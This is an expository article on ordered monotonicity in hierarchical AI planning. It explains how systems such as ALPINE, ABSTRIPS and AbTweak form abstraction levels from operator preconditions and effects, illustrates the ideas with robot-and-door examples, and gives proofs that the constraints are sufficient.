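# Ordered monotonicity and the automatic generation of abstraction hierarchies for planning

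## What is planning with levels of abstraction, and why generate the levels automatically?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs for finding sequences of actions that lead from one situation to another. A planner that searches for the whole sequence at once, in full detail, soon faces more possibilities than it can examine. Hierarchical planning reduces the search by first solving a simplified version of the problem that leaves out some facts about the world, then filling in the detail level by level. This helps only if the added detail does not undo what the planner has already settled. Ordered monotonicity is a property of the levels that ensures that it does not.

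Ordered monotonicity is part of a line of work on how to form abstraction levels. Knoblock (1989), in *Learning hierarchies of abstraction spaces*, presented ALPINE, a program that derives levels from descriptions of the available actions. He remarked that earlier research had mostly used such levels and had largely not explored how to form them.

### A robot, three rooms and two doors

Suppose a robot works in three rooms in a row. Door A joins rooms 1 and 2, and door B joins rooms 2 and 3. The robot can walk through an open door, and it can open or close any door of the room it is in.

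A *literal* is an atomic statement about this world, such as "the robot is in room 1", or the negation of one. "Door A is closed" serves here as the negation of "door A is open". A *state* is a set of atomic statements that describes the world at one moment, and in this example any statement missing from the set counts as false. An *operator* is an action described by its preconditions (what must hold before it) and its effects (what it makes true or false). Knoblock, in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, the main account of ALPINE, splits the effects into "adds" and "deletes". Three of the robot's operators look like this:

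| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from room 1 to room 2 | robot in room 1; door A open | robot in room 1 | robot in room 2 |
| Open door A from room 1 | robot in room 1; door A closed | none | door A open |
| Close door A from room 1 | robot in room 1; door A open | door A open | none |

The other rooms, doors and directions have operators of the same form. To apply an operator, the planner takes the deletes out of the state and puts the adds in:

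new state = (old state \ deletes) ∪ adds

A problem consists of an initial state and a goal, which is a partial description of the state the planner should reach. A plan is a sequence of operators. It is correct if each operator's preconditions hold when it is applied, and it solves the problem if the goal holds at the end.

Suppose the robot starts in room 1 with both doors closed, and the goal is "the robot is in room 3". The initial state then contains only the statement "the robot is in room 1". Opening door A adds "door A is open". Walking through it deletes "the robot is in room 1" and adds "the robot is in room 2". Opening door B and walking into room 3 completes the plan, which has four operators.

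### Solving from the top down

If the planner ignores the doors, walking from room 1 to room 2 requires only that the robot be in room 1, and the planner finds a two-step abstract plan of walking to room 2 and then to room 3. When the planner considers the doors again, each walking step has the unmet precondition that its door be open, so the planner inserts a door-opening step before each one. The resulting four-step plan is a *refinement* of the abstract plan, meaning that it keeps the abstract steps in order and adds steps to achieve the conditions the planner had ignored.

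With more levels, the planner repeats the procedure, using each refined plan as the abstract plan for the level below. Each literal has a number, and the version of the problem at a given level contains only the literals with that number or higher. Level 0 is the full problem. In the example, the robot's location has the number 1 and the doors have the number 0. The ordered series of versions is an *abstraction hierarchy*.

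Planning with levels can greatly reduce the search, because the number of sequences a planner may have to examine grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A problem with three possible actions at every step and a twelve-step solution has 3¹², or 531,441, sequences of that length. If the levels divide the work into four subproblems of three steps each, the planner has only 4 × 3³, or 108, sequences to examine. As long as the subproblems stay the same size, a longer problem only adds more of them, so the search grows in proportion to the length of the solution. Knoblock claims this change from exponential to linear growth only "under certain assumptions". It depends on the subproblems being smaller than the whole problem, and on the planner being able to solve each one without undoing those it solved before.

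His example is the design of a house. An architect plans the layout first, then the framing, then the positions of fixtures and outlets. If placing an outlet forces a change in the layout, the architect has to redo much of the later work, and dividing the problem into levels has helped little.

"Hierarchical planning" is also the name of a different technique. Planners such as NOAH and SIPE build a plan out of abstract operators and then expand each operator into more detailed ones, following rules that link the two. Knoblock calls this operator abstraction. ALPINE belongs to the other tradition, state abstraction, in which the description of the world itself becomes simpler. (The border is not sharp: a designer can get the effect of state abstraction in SIPE by controlling the order in which operators expand.)

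### Reduced and relaxed models

An abstract model can leave out the doors in two ways. A *reduced model* drops a literal from the states, goals, preconditions and effects, while a *relaxed model* drops it only from the preconditions.

The choice between the reduced and relaxed models made no difference in the first problem because the goal did not mention a door. It matters in a second problem, where the robot starts in room 1 with door A open and must end in room 2 with door A closed. The reduced model drops the door from the goal and leaves the operators for opening and closing doors with no effects, so the abstract plan has one step, walking to room 2. The relaxed model keeps the closed door in the goal and keeps the effects of the door operators. It removes only the requirement that a door be open before the robot walks through it.

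Both kinds of model are more permissive than the full problem. Any plan that solves the full problem also solves the simplified one, once the planner removes the same details from the plan. But a simplified problem can also have solutions that match nothing in the full problem. Knoblock calls this property "theorem increasing", a term from the logicians Giunchiglia and Walsh, meaning that everything provable in the full space is also provable in the abstract one, along with more.

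### How ABSTRIPS chose its levels

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) used relaxed models in ABSTRIPS, a modification of the robot planner STRIPS. ABSTRIPS was the first system to automate any part of building a hierarchy. It assigned a criticality value to each precondition of each operator. At a given level, the planner ignored preconditions with values below a threshold, and lowering the threshold brought them back.

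Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, complained that the literature described only vaguely how ABSTRIPS arrived at the values, and reconstructed the method. The user first supplies a partial order of the predicates, the kinds of statement that occur in the domain. ABSTRIPS places the preconditions that no operator can change, such as which rooms a door connects, at the top level. For each remaining precondition, it assumes that the preconditions higher in the user's order already hold, then looks for a short plan, a few steps long, to achieve it. Preconditions for which no short plan exists go to the second-highest level. The others count as details, and their place in the user's order determines how far down they go.

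In the STRIPS robot domain, where a robot pushes boxes between rooms and opens and closes doors, this yields four levels. The highest level contains the unchangeable facts. The second contains all the preconditions about which room something is in, plus some about doors and about being next to things. The third contains the remaining door preconditions, and the lowest contains the remaining "next to" preconditions.

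The reasoning behind the short-plan test is sensible, since the planner can postpone a condition that is easy to achieve. But Knoblock lists several weaknesses in the method. It is only partly automatic, because the levels depend in part on a partial order supplied by the user. It also puts all the difficult preconditions on one level, so most of the search still happens there.

The more serious fault is in the test itself, which treats each precondition as independent of the others. *Criticality Number*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture note on the method, states the underlying assumption that achieving a goal of lower criticality never undoes one of higher criticality. ABSTRIPS does not check this assumption. "The door is open" passes the short-plan test because a robot in the right room can walk up to the door and open it. But the test ignores what else that plan changes, and opening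 a door makes "the door is closed" false. If another part of the problem depends on the door being closed, "the door is open" cannot safely be treated as a detail.

PABLO, another system that generated levels, estimated how many steps it would take to achieve each predicate in the worst case and had the planner work first on those that needed the most. According to Knoblock, PABLO, like Sacerdoti's program, assumed that preconditions do not interact, so it could treat a subgoal as achievable when it was not.

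### The robot that walks through a closed door

The failure already occurs in the problem with the two-part goal, where the robot starts in room 1 with door A open and must end in room 2 with door A closed. In the relaxed model, walking no longer requires an open door, so two abstract plans of equal length solve the problem. In one, the robot walks to room 2 and then closes the door, which also works in the full problem. In the other, it closes the door first and then walks through the closed door to room 2. The relaxed problem contains no information that favours the first plan.

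If the planner chooses the other one, a problem appears at the next level down, where the walking step regains its precondition that door A be open. After the step that closes the door and before the walking step, the planner inserts a step to open it. This undoes "door A is closed", a goal that the abstract plan had achieved. The planner must then either look for a different abstract plan or add a step to close the door again from the far side. Adding the step gives a plan of close, open, walk, close, which works but has two unnecessary steps.

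Knoblock shows the same thing in a larger problem from the STRIPS domain, with seven rooms and five goals. Box a must end up in room 1, box b in room 6 and the robot in room 3, and two doors must be closed, including the one between rooms 1 and 2. With the levels from ABSTRIPS, the abstract plan moves box a into room 1, closes the door to that room, and then moves the robot out through the closed door, so refinement has to reopen it. On this problem, planning with the ABSTRIPS levels was nearly six times slower than planning with no levels. Knoblock ran the test in PRODIGY, an existing problem solver that he had extended to plan hierarchically, and he concedes that the search method of STRIPS would probably have suffered less.

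For the same problem, ALPINE instead puts the locations of the boxes at the top level, along with the unchangeable facts. It puts the robot's location and the status of the doors together on the level below, because closing a door can require the robot to move to a particular room first. A plan that leaves the robot on the wrong side of a closed door therefore fails at that level, before the planner adds more detail.

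### An older idea: keep what you have achieved

The principle that later work should leave earlier work intact goes back to an early program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). As Güvenir and Ernst (1990) describe it in *Learning Problem Solving Strategies Using Refinement and Macro Generation*, GPS compares the current state with the goal, finds the differences, and applies an operator relevant to the largest one. If that operator cannot yet be applied, GPS sets a new goal of making it applicable. GPS removes the hardest differences first and must not reintroduce any it has already removed.

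The order of the differences had to be determined, just like the levels of a hierarchy. Ernst and Goldstein (1982), in *Mechanical discovery of classes of problem-solving strategies*, wrote a program to find it. As Güvenir and Ernst describe the method, the program builds a matrix with a row for each candidate difference and a column for each operator. An entry is 1 if the operator affects the property in that row and 0 if it does not. The program then rearranges and merges rows and columns until the matrix is triangular. In a triangular matrix, the operators for a later difference have zeros in the rows of all the earlier ones, so using them cannot reintroduce an earlier difference.

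The door example shows that effects alone are not enough to guarantee a good order. Walking never changes a door, and opening or closing a door never moves the robot, so a planner that considered only effects could deal with the robot and the door in either order. But if it closes the door first, it cannot then move the robot without reopening the door, because an open door is a precondition of the move. Knoblock notes that the early orderings for GPS considered only effects. He credits Goldstein with adding a restriction that also covers preconditions, and calls the result analogous to ordered monotonicity.

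Goldstein's algorithm searched the possible differences for one that depended on no other, put it at the bottom of the order, and repeated this with the rest. Knoblock judged it less efficient than his own algorithm. Goldstein's algorithm also could not group differences when no acceptable order existed, which is a practical limitation. Güvenir and Ernst, for example, cite Rubik's Cube as a puzzle with no order in which a solver can achieve the subgoals one after another using single turns.

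### What Knoblock wanted from automatic levels

One aim was to automate the design of the levels. In *Automatically generating abstractions for problem-solving*, Knoblock (1991) observed that good abstractions are often difficult to find and that the designer of a domain had to engineer them manually. In a later article, he called the process "largely a black art" because the properties of an effective hierarchy were poorly understood. ABSTRIPS had relieved the designer of some of this work but still needed an initial ordering, which ALPINE does not need.

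The other aim was to fit the levels to each problem. Most hierarchical planners used one fixed hierarchy for a whole domain, but a single hierarchy cannot suit every problem in it. For example, doors are a detail when the task is to move boxes between rooms, because the robot can open them as it goes, but they may be more than a detail when the goal mentions a door.

In another problem with the three rooms, both doors are open and the robot starts in room 1. It must finish there with door B, between rooms 2 and 3, closed. If the doors are dropped from the model and the goal, the robot is already where it should be, so the abstract plan is empty. When the doors are put back, the robot has to walk to room 2, close door B and return. Closing the door requires changing the robot's location, which the abstract level had settled. Using a reduced model doesn't by itself prevent this. For this problem,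 the robot's location and the doors belong on the same level, while for the earlier trip to room 3, keeping them apart was safe and took less work.

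## What exactly does ordered monotonicity guarantee?

Keeping the doors on a lower level than the robot's location worked for the trip to room 3, because the steps added at the lower level only open doors. It didn't work when the robot had to close door B and come back, because two of the added steps move the robot, changing its location, which is a higher-level literal. Ordered monotonicity requires that, however a planner fills in the detail, no added step may change a higher-level literal.

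In *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, Knoblock (1990) proposed a "monotonicity property" as a heuristic for evaluating abstraction levels. In *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning*, Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang (1991) then defined the relation between an abstract plan and its refinement. They complained that without such definitions it was hard to judge the value of ABSTRIPS-style abstraction. Knoblock's main account of ALPINE builds on that joint work and defines ordered monotonicity through a series of definitions, each using the earlier ones.

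### Steps that contribute to the goal

For an operator α, let Pre(α) be its preconditions and Eff(α) its effects. Deleting a literal counts as making its negation true. The expression α ≺ β means that α comes before β in the plan.

The chain starts with *establishment*. In a correct plan, α establishes p for β if

α ≺ β, p ∈ Eff(α) ∩ Pre(β), and no operator between α and β has p among its effects.

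In words, α is the last operator before β to make p true. No operator between them can make p false, because another operator would then have to make p true again before β, and that operator would be the establisher instead. On the trip to room 3, opening door A establishes "door A is open" for the first walk. The first walk establishes "the robot is in room 2" for two later steps, opening door B and walking to room 3.

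*Justification* uses establishment to identify the steps that contribute something. An operator α is justified with respect to a set of goals G if it has an effect u for which one of these holds:

- u ∈ G, and no later operator has u among its effects; or
- α establishes u for an operator that is itself justified.

A plan is justified if all its operators are. A planner can delete the unjustified ones, and the plan still works.

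This is a weak test. In *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, Fink gives the example of a plan for boiling water that fills a cup, empties it, fills it again and puts it in a microwave. Filling requires an empty cup and emptying requires a full one, so each step establishes something for the next, and all four count as justified even though filling the cup once would have been enough. A plan that closes a door, opens it, walks through and closes it again passes for the same reason. Fink defines stricter tests, but he proves that the strictest, which requires that no set of steps be removable, leads to an NP-complete problem, for which there is no known efficient general method.

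### When one plan refines another

Suppose Πᵢ is a plan that solves a problem at level i, and let Mᵢ be the operation that drops every literal below level i. A plan Πᵢ₋₁ is a refinement of Πᵢ if it solves the problem at level i − 1 and there is a one-to-one function c from the operators of Πᵢ to those of Πᵢ₋₁ such that

- (a) Mᵢ(c(α)) = α for every α in Πᵢ;
- (b) if α ≺ β in Πᵢ, then c(α) ≺ c(β) in Πᵢ₋₁;
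- (c) every other operator in Πᵢ₋₁ is justified with respect to some precondition p of some c(β), where Level(p) = i − 1.

The function c, which Knoblock calls the correspondence function, pairs each abstract step with its more detailed version. Under (a), the detailed version differs from the abstract step only in literals that the abstract level omits. Under (b), the steps keep their order. Under (c), each inserted step must help to achieve a condition newly reintroduced at the more detailed level.

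Condition (c) restricts the purpose of an inserted step but not its side effects. A step inserted to achieve a level i − 1 literal can have higher-level preconditions, which may require still more steps. It can also undo higher-level literals that the abstract plan had established, so a refinement in this sense can damage the abstract plan.

There is also a gap in (c), which mentions preconditions but not goals. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. ALPINE gives each disk its own level, with the largest at the top. If three disks must go from peg 1 to peg 3, the most abstract plan has one step, moving the large disk to peg 3. At the next level, the medium disk must first move to peg 2, which is a precondition of moving the large disk. It must then move from peg 2 to peg 3, and this second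 move is needed only to achieve the goal. Taken literally, (c) forbids the second move, so the puzzle has no refinement.

In the problem with door B, the abstract plan can be empty because the robot starts where it must finish. An empty plan has no preconditions for an inserted step to achieve, so under the literal definition it has no refinements. A rule about "every refinement" is then trivially true, so the separation of levels that failed would still satisfy the definition.

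Part of the repair is to treat the goals as preconditions of a final step with no effects. Yang and Tenenberg (1990), in *ABTWEAK*, put such a step at the end of every plan, and Fink uses the same device in one of his proofs. At each level, the final step keeps only the goals that belong to that level or a higher one. Condition (c) then covers the goals just reintroduced into the model, such as the medium disk's place on peg 3.

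In the problem with door B, closing the door now serves a goal, and walking to room 2 makes that possible, but walking back serves only "the robot is in room 1", a higher-level condition. Read literally, (c) still allows no refinement of the empty plan. It must therefore also allow steps that restore a higher-level condition after a step inserted for a level i − 1 condition has undone it. Knoblock's discussion of ABSTRIPS fits this reading. When refinement reopens a door that the abstract plan had closed, he counts this as violating ordered monotonicity, and notes that the planner must then backtrack or add steps to close the door again. The remaining definitions need both additions to (c) to work as intended.

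### From one refinement to every refinement

An *ordered refinement* is a refinement of a justified abstract plan that meets one further condition:

if an operator in Πᵢ₋₁ adds or deletes a literal l with Level(l) ≥ i, then that operator is c(α) for some α in Πᵢ.

Only steps that came from the abstract plan may add or delete the abstract plan's literals. An inserted step may not add one of these literals even if it is already true.

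A hierarchy is *ordered monotonic* if this holds without exception:

for every problem ρ, every level i > 0 and every justified plan Πᵢ that solves Mᵢ(ρ), every refinement of Πᵢ at level i − 1 is an ordered refinement.

The problem-specific version applies the same definition to a single problem ρ. It is easier to satisfy because a hierarchy that meets the definition for ρ may still violate it for other problems in the domain.

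For the problem with door B, the hierarchy with doors at the bottom does not qualify. The empty abstract plan has a refinement in which the robot walks to room 2, closes the door and walks back, and both walks are inserted steps that change a higher-level literal. One such refinement of one abstract plan is enough to disqualify a hierarchy. The same three steps are also an ordered refinement of a different abstract plan, "walk to room 2, walk back to room 1", which solves the abstract problem too and counts as justified. Starting from that plan, the planner would have had to insert only the closing of the door.

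The rule covers every refinement, including wasteful ones. On the trip to room 3, a refinement could have the robot reach room 2, return to room 1, go back to room 2 and only then open door B. The second arrival in room 2 is the last step to establish "the robot is in room 2" for opening the door, so the extra walks count as justified. Because these inserted steps move the robot, the separation of doors and location fails even for this trip if the definition is read literally.

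In practice it is safe there with a planner that adds steps only for conditions that do not already hold, because the robot is already in room 2 when it needs to open the door. ALPINE relies on its planner behaving this way. Stricter definitions of justification would exclude such detours. Knoblock acknowledges that Fink's do, but doubts that they would lead to better hierarchies than ALPINE's.

### A robot with switches

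*Forbidding Preconditions and Ordered Abstraction Hierarchies*, by Fink and Yang, gives an example that fully satisfies the definition. A robot travels between rooms and turns switches on and off. The switches are on level 1 and the robot's position is on level 0.

Suppose five rooms lie along a corridor. The robot is in room 1, and rooms 2 and 5 each have a switch that is off. The goal is to have both switches on. Moving to a neighbouring room requires only that the robot be in the room it leaves. Turning a switch on requires that the robot be in the same room and that the switch be off. The abstract plan ignores the robot's position, so it has two steps, one to turn on each switch. At level 0, each step regains the precondition that the robot be in the switch's room, and the planner inserts moves to achieve it.

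No inserted step can change a switch. Condition (c) requires each such step to help achieve a level 0 literal, which here means a position of the robot. Only moves change the robot's position, and a move depends only on an earlier position, so any chain of steps that leads to a position consists entirely of moves. Moves leave every switch as it was, so a further step has no switch to restore. The robot can move up and down the corridor any number of times without breaking the rule, and the argument holds for every problem in the domain.

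Reversing the levels breaks ordered monotonicity. If the robot must turn on the switch in room 2 and end in room 1, a plan that considers only positions can be empty, and the planner then has to insert moves to reach the switch.

Doors differ from switches because they affect where the robot can walk. Suppose the doors are on the higher level and the robot's location is on the lower one. If the robot is in room 1 with door A closed and must close door B, the abstract plan has a single step, closing door B. But to reach door B, the robot must first open door A, which changes a literal on the higher level. In the three-room world, neither order of the levels is ordered monotonic.

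The example also shows why condition (c) is needed. Without it, a refinement could turn a switch on, off and on again. All three steps would count as justified, since turning a switch off requires it to be on and turning it on requires it to be off. Fink informally describes refinement as inserting steps to satisfy the lower-level preconditions, but his formal definition omits this requirement and so, read literally, would reject even the hierarchy of switches and positions.

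### What stays fixed

By definition, a refinement keeps all the abstract steps in their original order, whether or not the hierarchy is ordered monotonic. Ordered monotonicity adds the restriction on the inserted steps.

Together they ensure that each abstract step makes the same changes to the higher-level literals in the detailed plan as in the abstract one, in the same order, and that no other step changes those literals in between. If we look only at those literals, the two plans pass through the same sequence of states, apart from pauses while the inserted steps run. So if α established p for β in the abstract plan, c(α) still establishes p for c(β), and every goal on the higher levels still holds at the end. The protection also covers higher-level literals that no step relies on.

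The guarantee also carries over from level to level. When the planner moves from level 2 to level 1, the inserted steps do not change literals at level 2 or above, and when it moves on to level 0, they do not change literals at level 1 or above. The definition applies only to justified plans, so the planner has to remove unjustified steps before each descent. Fink shows that in an ordered refinement this never removes a step that came from the abstract plan, because no inserted step establishes a higher-level condition in its place.

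Fink also proposed a looser version, the *semi-ordered* refinement, in which inserted steps may change higher-level literals as long as the planner can remove all such steps together and still have a correct plan. Removing them, along with any steps that no longer contribute, leaves an ordered refinement. The looser rule therefore gives the same protection after an extra pass over the plan.

### What can still go wrong

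Ordered monotonicity constrains how every refinement of an abstract plan must behave, but it doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists. If an abstract plan has none, the property holds for it trivially, and the planner must backtrack to find another abstract plan. Knoblock calls ordered monotonicity a heuristic for this reason. A hierarchy can satisfy it and still slow the planner down if too many of its abstract plans cannot be refined. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) studied the separate property that every abstract plan can be refined whenever the problem is solvable.

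Even when a refinement exists, it can be needlessly long. In the corridor, the planner has no basis at the level of the switches for choosing which to turn on first. If the abstract plan starts with room 2, the robot makes four moves, one to the first switch and three to the second, but if it starts with room 5, the robot makes seven, four there and three back. Both plans satisfy the property. Since a refinement must keep the abstract steps in order, the planner cannot shorten the second route without abandoning the abstract plan.

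The property also doesn't protect literals on the lower levels. If each move drains the robot's battery, and the battery's charge is a level 0 literal like the robot's position, the longer route can leave the battery empty and still be an ordered refinement. The planner will keep the battery charged only if a goal or precondition requires it.

Even the abstract steps can have effects that the abstract plan does not show. In one of the domains Knoblock used, pushing a box through a door also moves the robot into the next room. If boxes are on a higher level than the robot, the abstract operator changes only the box's position, and the robot's change of room appears at a lower level. The rule exempts this effect because the step came from the abstract plan and the literal belongs to a lower level, either of which would be enough.

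Finally, a hierarchy with a single level is always ordered monotonic, because it has no level above 0 for the rule to apply to. Ordered monotonicity therefore doesn't guarantee that a hierarchy divides the problem at all.

### Protecting the plan during search

A planner can also use levels that do not have the property and check for damage as it plans. AbTweak, which Yang and Tenenberg presented in 1990, does this. It combines the levels of ABSTRIPS with TWEAK, an earlier planner that orders steps only when it has to. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, give the example of drilling a hole in a block of wood and nailing a plate to it. The order does not matter unless a nail would stick into the space for the hole, in which case the drilling has to come first. Like ABSTRIPS, AbTweak uses relaxed models, which keep all effects and goals.

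AbTweak looks for *monotonic* refinements. Yang and Tenenberg, who credit Knoblock with the original idea, define them through the correspondence function:

if α establishes p for β in Πᵢ, then c(α) establishes p for c(β) in Πᵢ₋₁.

A hierarchy has the monotonic property if every problem solvable at level 0 has at least one chain of plans from the top level to level 0 in which each plan is a monotonic refinement of the one above.

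This requirement is much weaker than ordered monotonicity. It requires only one good abstract plan with one good refinement at each level, whereas ordered monotonicity requires every refinement of every justified abstract plan to leave the literals of the abstract space unchanged. Every hierarchy satisfies the weaker requirement, whatever level each literal is assigned to.

The proof works backwards from any correct plan for the full problem. Dropping the preconditions that belong to level 0 leaves the plan correct, because removing a precondition cannot make an operator inapplicable. Some steps may now be unjustified, since they served only the dropped preconditions. Removing them gives a correct plan for level 1. The original plan is a monotonic refinement of this plan, because the level 1 plan contains only establishments that were already in the original. Repeating this at each level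 gives the whole chain. On the trip to room 3, the two door-opening steps have no purpose once the door preconditions are dropped, and removing those steps leaves the two walks.

Since some abstract plan has a refinement that preserves its establishments, a planner can discard any partial refinement that destroys one and still find a solution. For example, in one abstract plan the robot closes door A and then walks through it. The closing step establishes "door A is closed" for the final step, and reopening the door for the walk would destroy that establishment. AbTweak discards the plan at that point instead of adding a second closing step, and tries the plan in which the robot walks first.

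Yang, Tenenberg and Woods (1995), in *On the Implementation and Evaluation of AbTweak*, sketch a more general argument for why this never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. They compare AbTweak with a version of TWEAK that protects every establishment as soon as it makes it. That stricter planner is complete, meaning that its search space contains a path to a solution whenever one exists. AbTweak protects only some of the same establishments, so it rules out less and must be complete too. The search does lose some solutions, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one remains reachable.

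The protection is also narrower than under ordered monotonicity. When the order of steps isn't yet fixed, a precondition can have several possible establishers, and AbTweak requires only that one of them be kept. It does not protect establishments on the level where it is planning. And once β has used p, a later step may change p, as long as no other abstract step or goal depends on it. In an ordered monotonic hierarchy, no inserted step may change p at any point in the plan.

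### What each approach costs

AbTweak's freedom comes with more search. The monotonic property guarantees that some abstract plan can be refined without damage, but it doesn't identify which one. The planner also can't try one plan until it fails and then move to the next, because the search for a refinement may run forever when none exists. A planner that searches each level completely before returning to the one above can therefore miss a solution that exists.

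The remedy is to alternate, spending a little effort on refining one abstract plan, a little on the next and then returning to the first. Yang and colleagues compare this to Cantor's enumeration of the fractions, which runs diagonally through an infinite table and so reaches every entry without first having to finish a row. Treating all plans alike wastes effort on abstract alternatives that the planner may never need, so AbTweak can favour plans that have already reached the lower levels. In this strategy, called Left-Wedge, a plan Π at level i has the adjusted cost

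newcost(Π) = cost(Π) − lw(i),

where the discount lw(i) is zero at the top level and grows towards the bottom. The planner always works next on the plan with the lowest adjusted cost. This pays off if the first abstract plans are usually good ones, which again depends on the choice of levels.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, AbTweak generally did better when it enforced the monotonic property than when it did not. But in *Evaluating the Utility of Goal Protection and Search Strategies in Abstract Planning*, Woods, Yang and Tenenberg distinguish several versions of the property that affect performance differently, and warn that some kinds of protection may make planning less efficient.

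The completeness argument can also fail when AbTweak, like many planners, uses an operator only for its primary effects, the ones that a designer has marked as its purpose. Yang and colleagues found that if those effects belong to low levels, some solvable problems may have no abstract plan with a monotonic refinement, and the search at the abstract level then never ends.

With reduced models, a planner that uses an ordered monotonic hierarchy does not need to test for damaged establishments, because no refinement can damage one. Instead, when the levels are chosen, before planning starts, a program can check conditions sufficient for ordered monotonicity by inspecting the operators' preconditions and effects. The planner may still have to backtrack if it reaches an abstract plan that has no refinement.

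Ordered monotonicity requires the levels to exclude every possible interaction, including those a sensible planner would rarely or never encounter. Knoblock concedes that this may be more restrictive than necessary. When the goal is for the robot to be in room 2 with door A closed, AbTweak can treat the door as a detail and lose only the time it spends on one bad abstract plan. Ordered monotonicity rules out that separation, so the planner has to work out the robot's route and the state of the door together.

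## How are the levels computed from preconditions and effects?

Ordered monotonicity is a claim about every refinement of every justified abstract plan. Even a small problem can have infinitely many refinements, so no program can check them one by one. Knoblock instead examines the operators, which are finite.

An inserted step can disturb a higher level in two ways. It may change a higher-level literal as a side effect, or it may have a precondition that the planner can achieve only by inserting another step that changes such a literal. A program can detect both possibilities from the operators' preconditions and effects, so it can choose levels that prevent them.

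### Two constraints on each operator

Knoblock calls the basic set of constraints Restriction 1. For every operator α in the domain, every precondition p in Pre(α) and every pair of effects e and e′ in Eff(α),

- Level(e) = Level(e′)
- Level(e) ≥ Level(p)

In words, all the effects of an operator share a level, and none of its preconditions lies above them.

The rule about effects deals with side effects. Pushing a box through a door moves both the box and the robot, so the rule puts their locations on the same level. If the box's location were on a higher level than the robot's, a planner trying to get the robot into the next room could insert a push, which would also move the box.

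The rule about preconditions prevents the planner from changing higher-level literals indirectly. Fink and Yang explain that when a planner inserts an operator to achieve a literal, it may then have to achieve the operator's own preconditions. If these are no higher than the literal, the steps that achieve them will not change anything higher either. They apply the rule only to preconditions that some operator can achieve. For example, no operator can change which rooms a door connects, so the planner never inserts one for that purpose.

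In the example of the robot that turns on switches along a corridor of five rooms, each move changes two literals, one for the room the robot leaves and one for the room it enters. The position literals for neighbouring rooms must therefore share a level, and since the rooms form a chain, all five share one level. Turning on the switch in room 2 changes only that switch and requires the robot to be in room 2, so the switch cannot be on a lower level than the positions. The constraints allow it to be on a higher level because moving does not depend on any switch.

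With three rooms and two doors, the constraints force all the literals onto one level. Walking changes the robot's location and requires an open door, so the location cannot be on a lower level than the door. Opening a door changes the door's state and requires the robot to be in a particular room, so the door cannot be on a lower level than the location. This result agrees with the earlier finding that neither order is safe for every problem in that world.

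### Why the constraints are sufficient

Knoblock first proves a lemma about plans for a single literal:

**Lemma 1.** If a hierarchy satisfies Restriction 1, no operator in a justified plan for achieving a literal l adds or deletes a literal on a higher level than l.

Since the plan is justified, each operator either makes l true or establishes a precondition for another operator that contributes to l. These links form what Knoblock calls a proof graph, with l at its root. An operator's depth is the smallest number of links between it and l. If l is "the robot is in room 3" and the robot starts in room 1 of the corridor, the move from room 2 to room 3 has depth 1, and the move from room 1 to room 2 has depth 2.

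The proof shows by induction on depth that Level(l) ≥ Level(e) for every effect e of every operator in the plan.

- *Depth 1.* The operator achieves l, so l is one of its effects. Its effects all share a level, so they are all on the level of l.
- *Depth k + 1.* Suppose the claim holds for operators at depth k. An operator α at depth k + 1 establishes a precondition p for some operator β at depth k. Let e be any effect of β. By assumption, Level(l) ≥ Level(e). Since p is a precondition of β, Level(e) ≥ Level(p). Together these give Level(l) ≥ Level(p). But p is also an effect of α, and all the effects of α share a level, so none of them lies above l.

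The levels therefore never rise as one moves away from l through the graph. The argument uses a precondition's level only where some operator establishes that precondition, so Fink and Yang can safely exempt preconditions that no operator can achieve.

**Theorem 1.** Every hierarchy that satisfies Restriction 1 is ordered monotonic.

Suppose such a hierarchy is not ordered monotonic. Then some justified abstract plan at level i has a refinement with an inserted operator γ that changes a literal at level i or above. By condition (c) in the definition of refinement, γ must help achieve some literal p at level i − 1. By the lemma with l = p, γ changes no literal above level i − 1, which is a contradiction.

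The proof also covers the two additions to condition (c). A step inserted for a newly reintroduced goal still serves a literal at level i − 1, so the lemma applies. Under Restriction 1, no inserted step undoes a higher-level condition, so no steps are needed to restore one.

The theorem shows that Restriction 1 is sufficient for ordered monotonicity, but a hierarchy can violate the restriction and still be ordered monotonic. Fink and Yang later looked for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

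### Constraints for one goal

Restriction 1 has to cover every problem in the domain, including interactions that may have no bearing on the problem at hand. For a single problem, Knoblock keeps only the constraints that matter to its goal, and to identify them he defines *relevant effects*. An effect e of an operator is relevant to a set of goals G if

- e ∈ G, or
- e is a precondition of some operator that itself has a relevant effect.

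The definition works backwards from the goal, first picking out the effects that achieve a goal directly, then the effects that supply preconditions for the operators that have those effects, and so on.

Restriction 2 applies to each operator α that has a relevant effect. For every relevant effect e of α, every effect e′ in Eff(α) and every precondition p in Pre(α),

- Level(e) ≥ Level(e′)
- Level(e) ≥ Level(p)

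This restriction replaces Restriction 1's equality between effects with an inequality. Two relevant effects of the same operator must still share a level, since neither may be below the other. But a side effect that does not serve the goal may now be at a lower level. An operator with no relevant effects imposes no constraints.

Suppose that every move in the corridor dirties the floor, deleting "the floor is clean", and that an automatic cleaning system can make the floor clean again with no preconditions. The goal is to have the switch in room 2 on and the floor clean. Under Restriction 1, the robot's position and the state of the floor must share a level because each move changes both.

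Under Restriction 2, the state of the floor can be on a lower level than the robot's position. No goal or precondition requires a dirty floor, so dirtying the floor is not a relevant effect of moving, while reaching a new room is. Cleaning the floor does have a relevant effect, but it has no preconditions and no other effects, so it adds no constraint. This allows three levels, with the switch at the top, the robot's position in the middle and the floor at the bottom. The planner first adds a step to turn on the switch, then plans the route, and finally adds a cleaning step at the end of the plan, which changes neither the switch nor the robot's position.

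Restriction 2 still rules out placing the floor on a higher level than the positions, because moves inserted later would then make the floor dirty and undo a condition that the abstract plan had established.

**Theorem 2.** Every hierarchy that satisfies Restriction 2 for a problem is ordered monotonic for that problem.

The proof follows the same steps. At depth 1, the operator achieves l, so its other effects are at or below the level of l. At depth k + 1, α establishes a precondition p for β, and β has a relevant effect q through which it contributes to l. By induction, Level(l) ≥ Level(q), and by Restriction 2, Level(q) ≥ Level(p). Since β has a relevant effect and p is one of its preconditions, p is a relevant effect of α. The other effects of α are therefore at or below the level of p, and so at or below the level of l.

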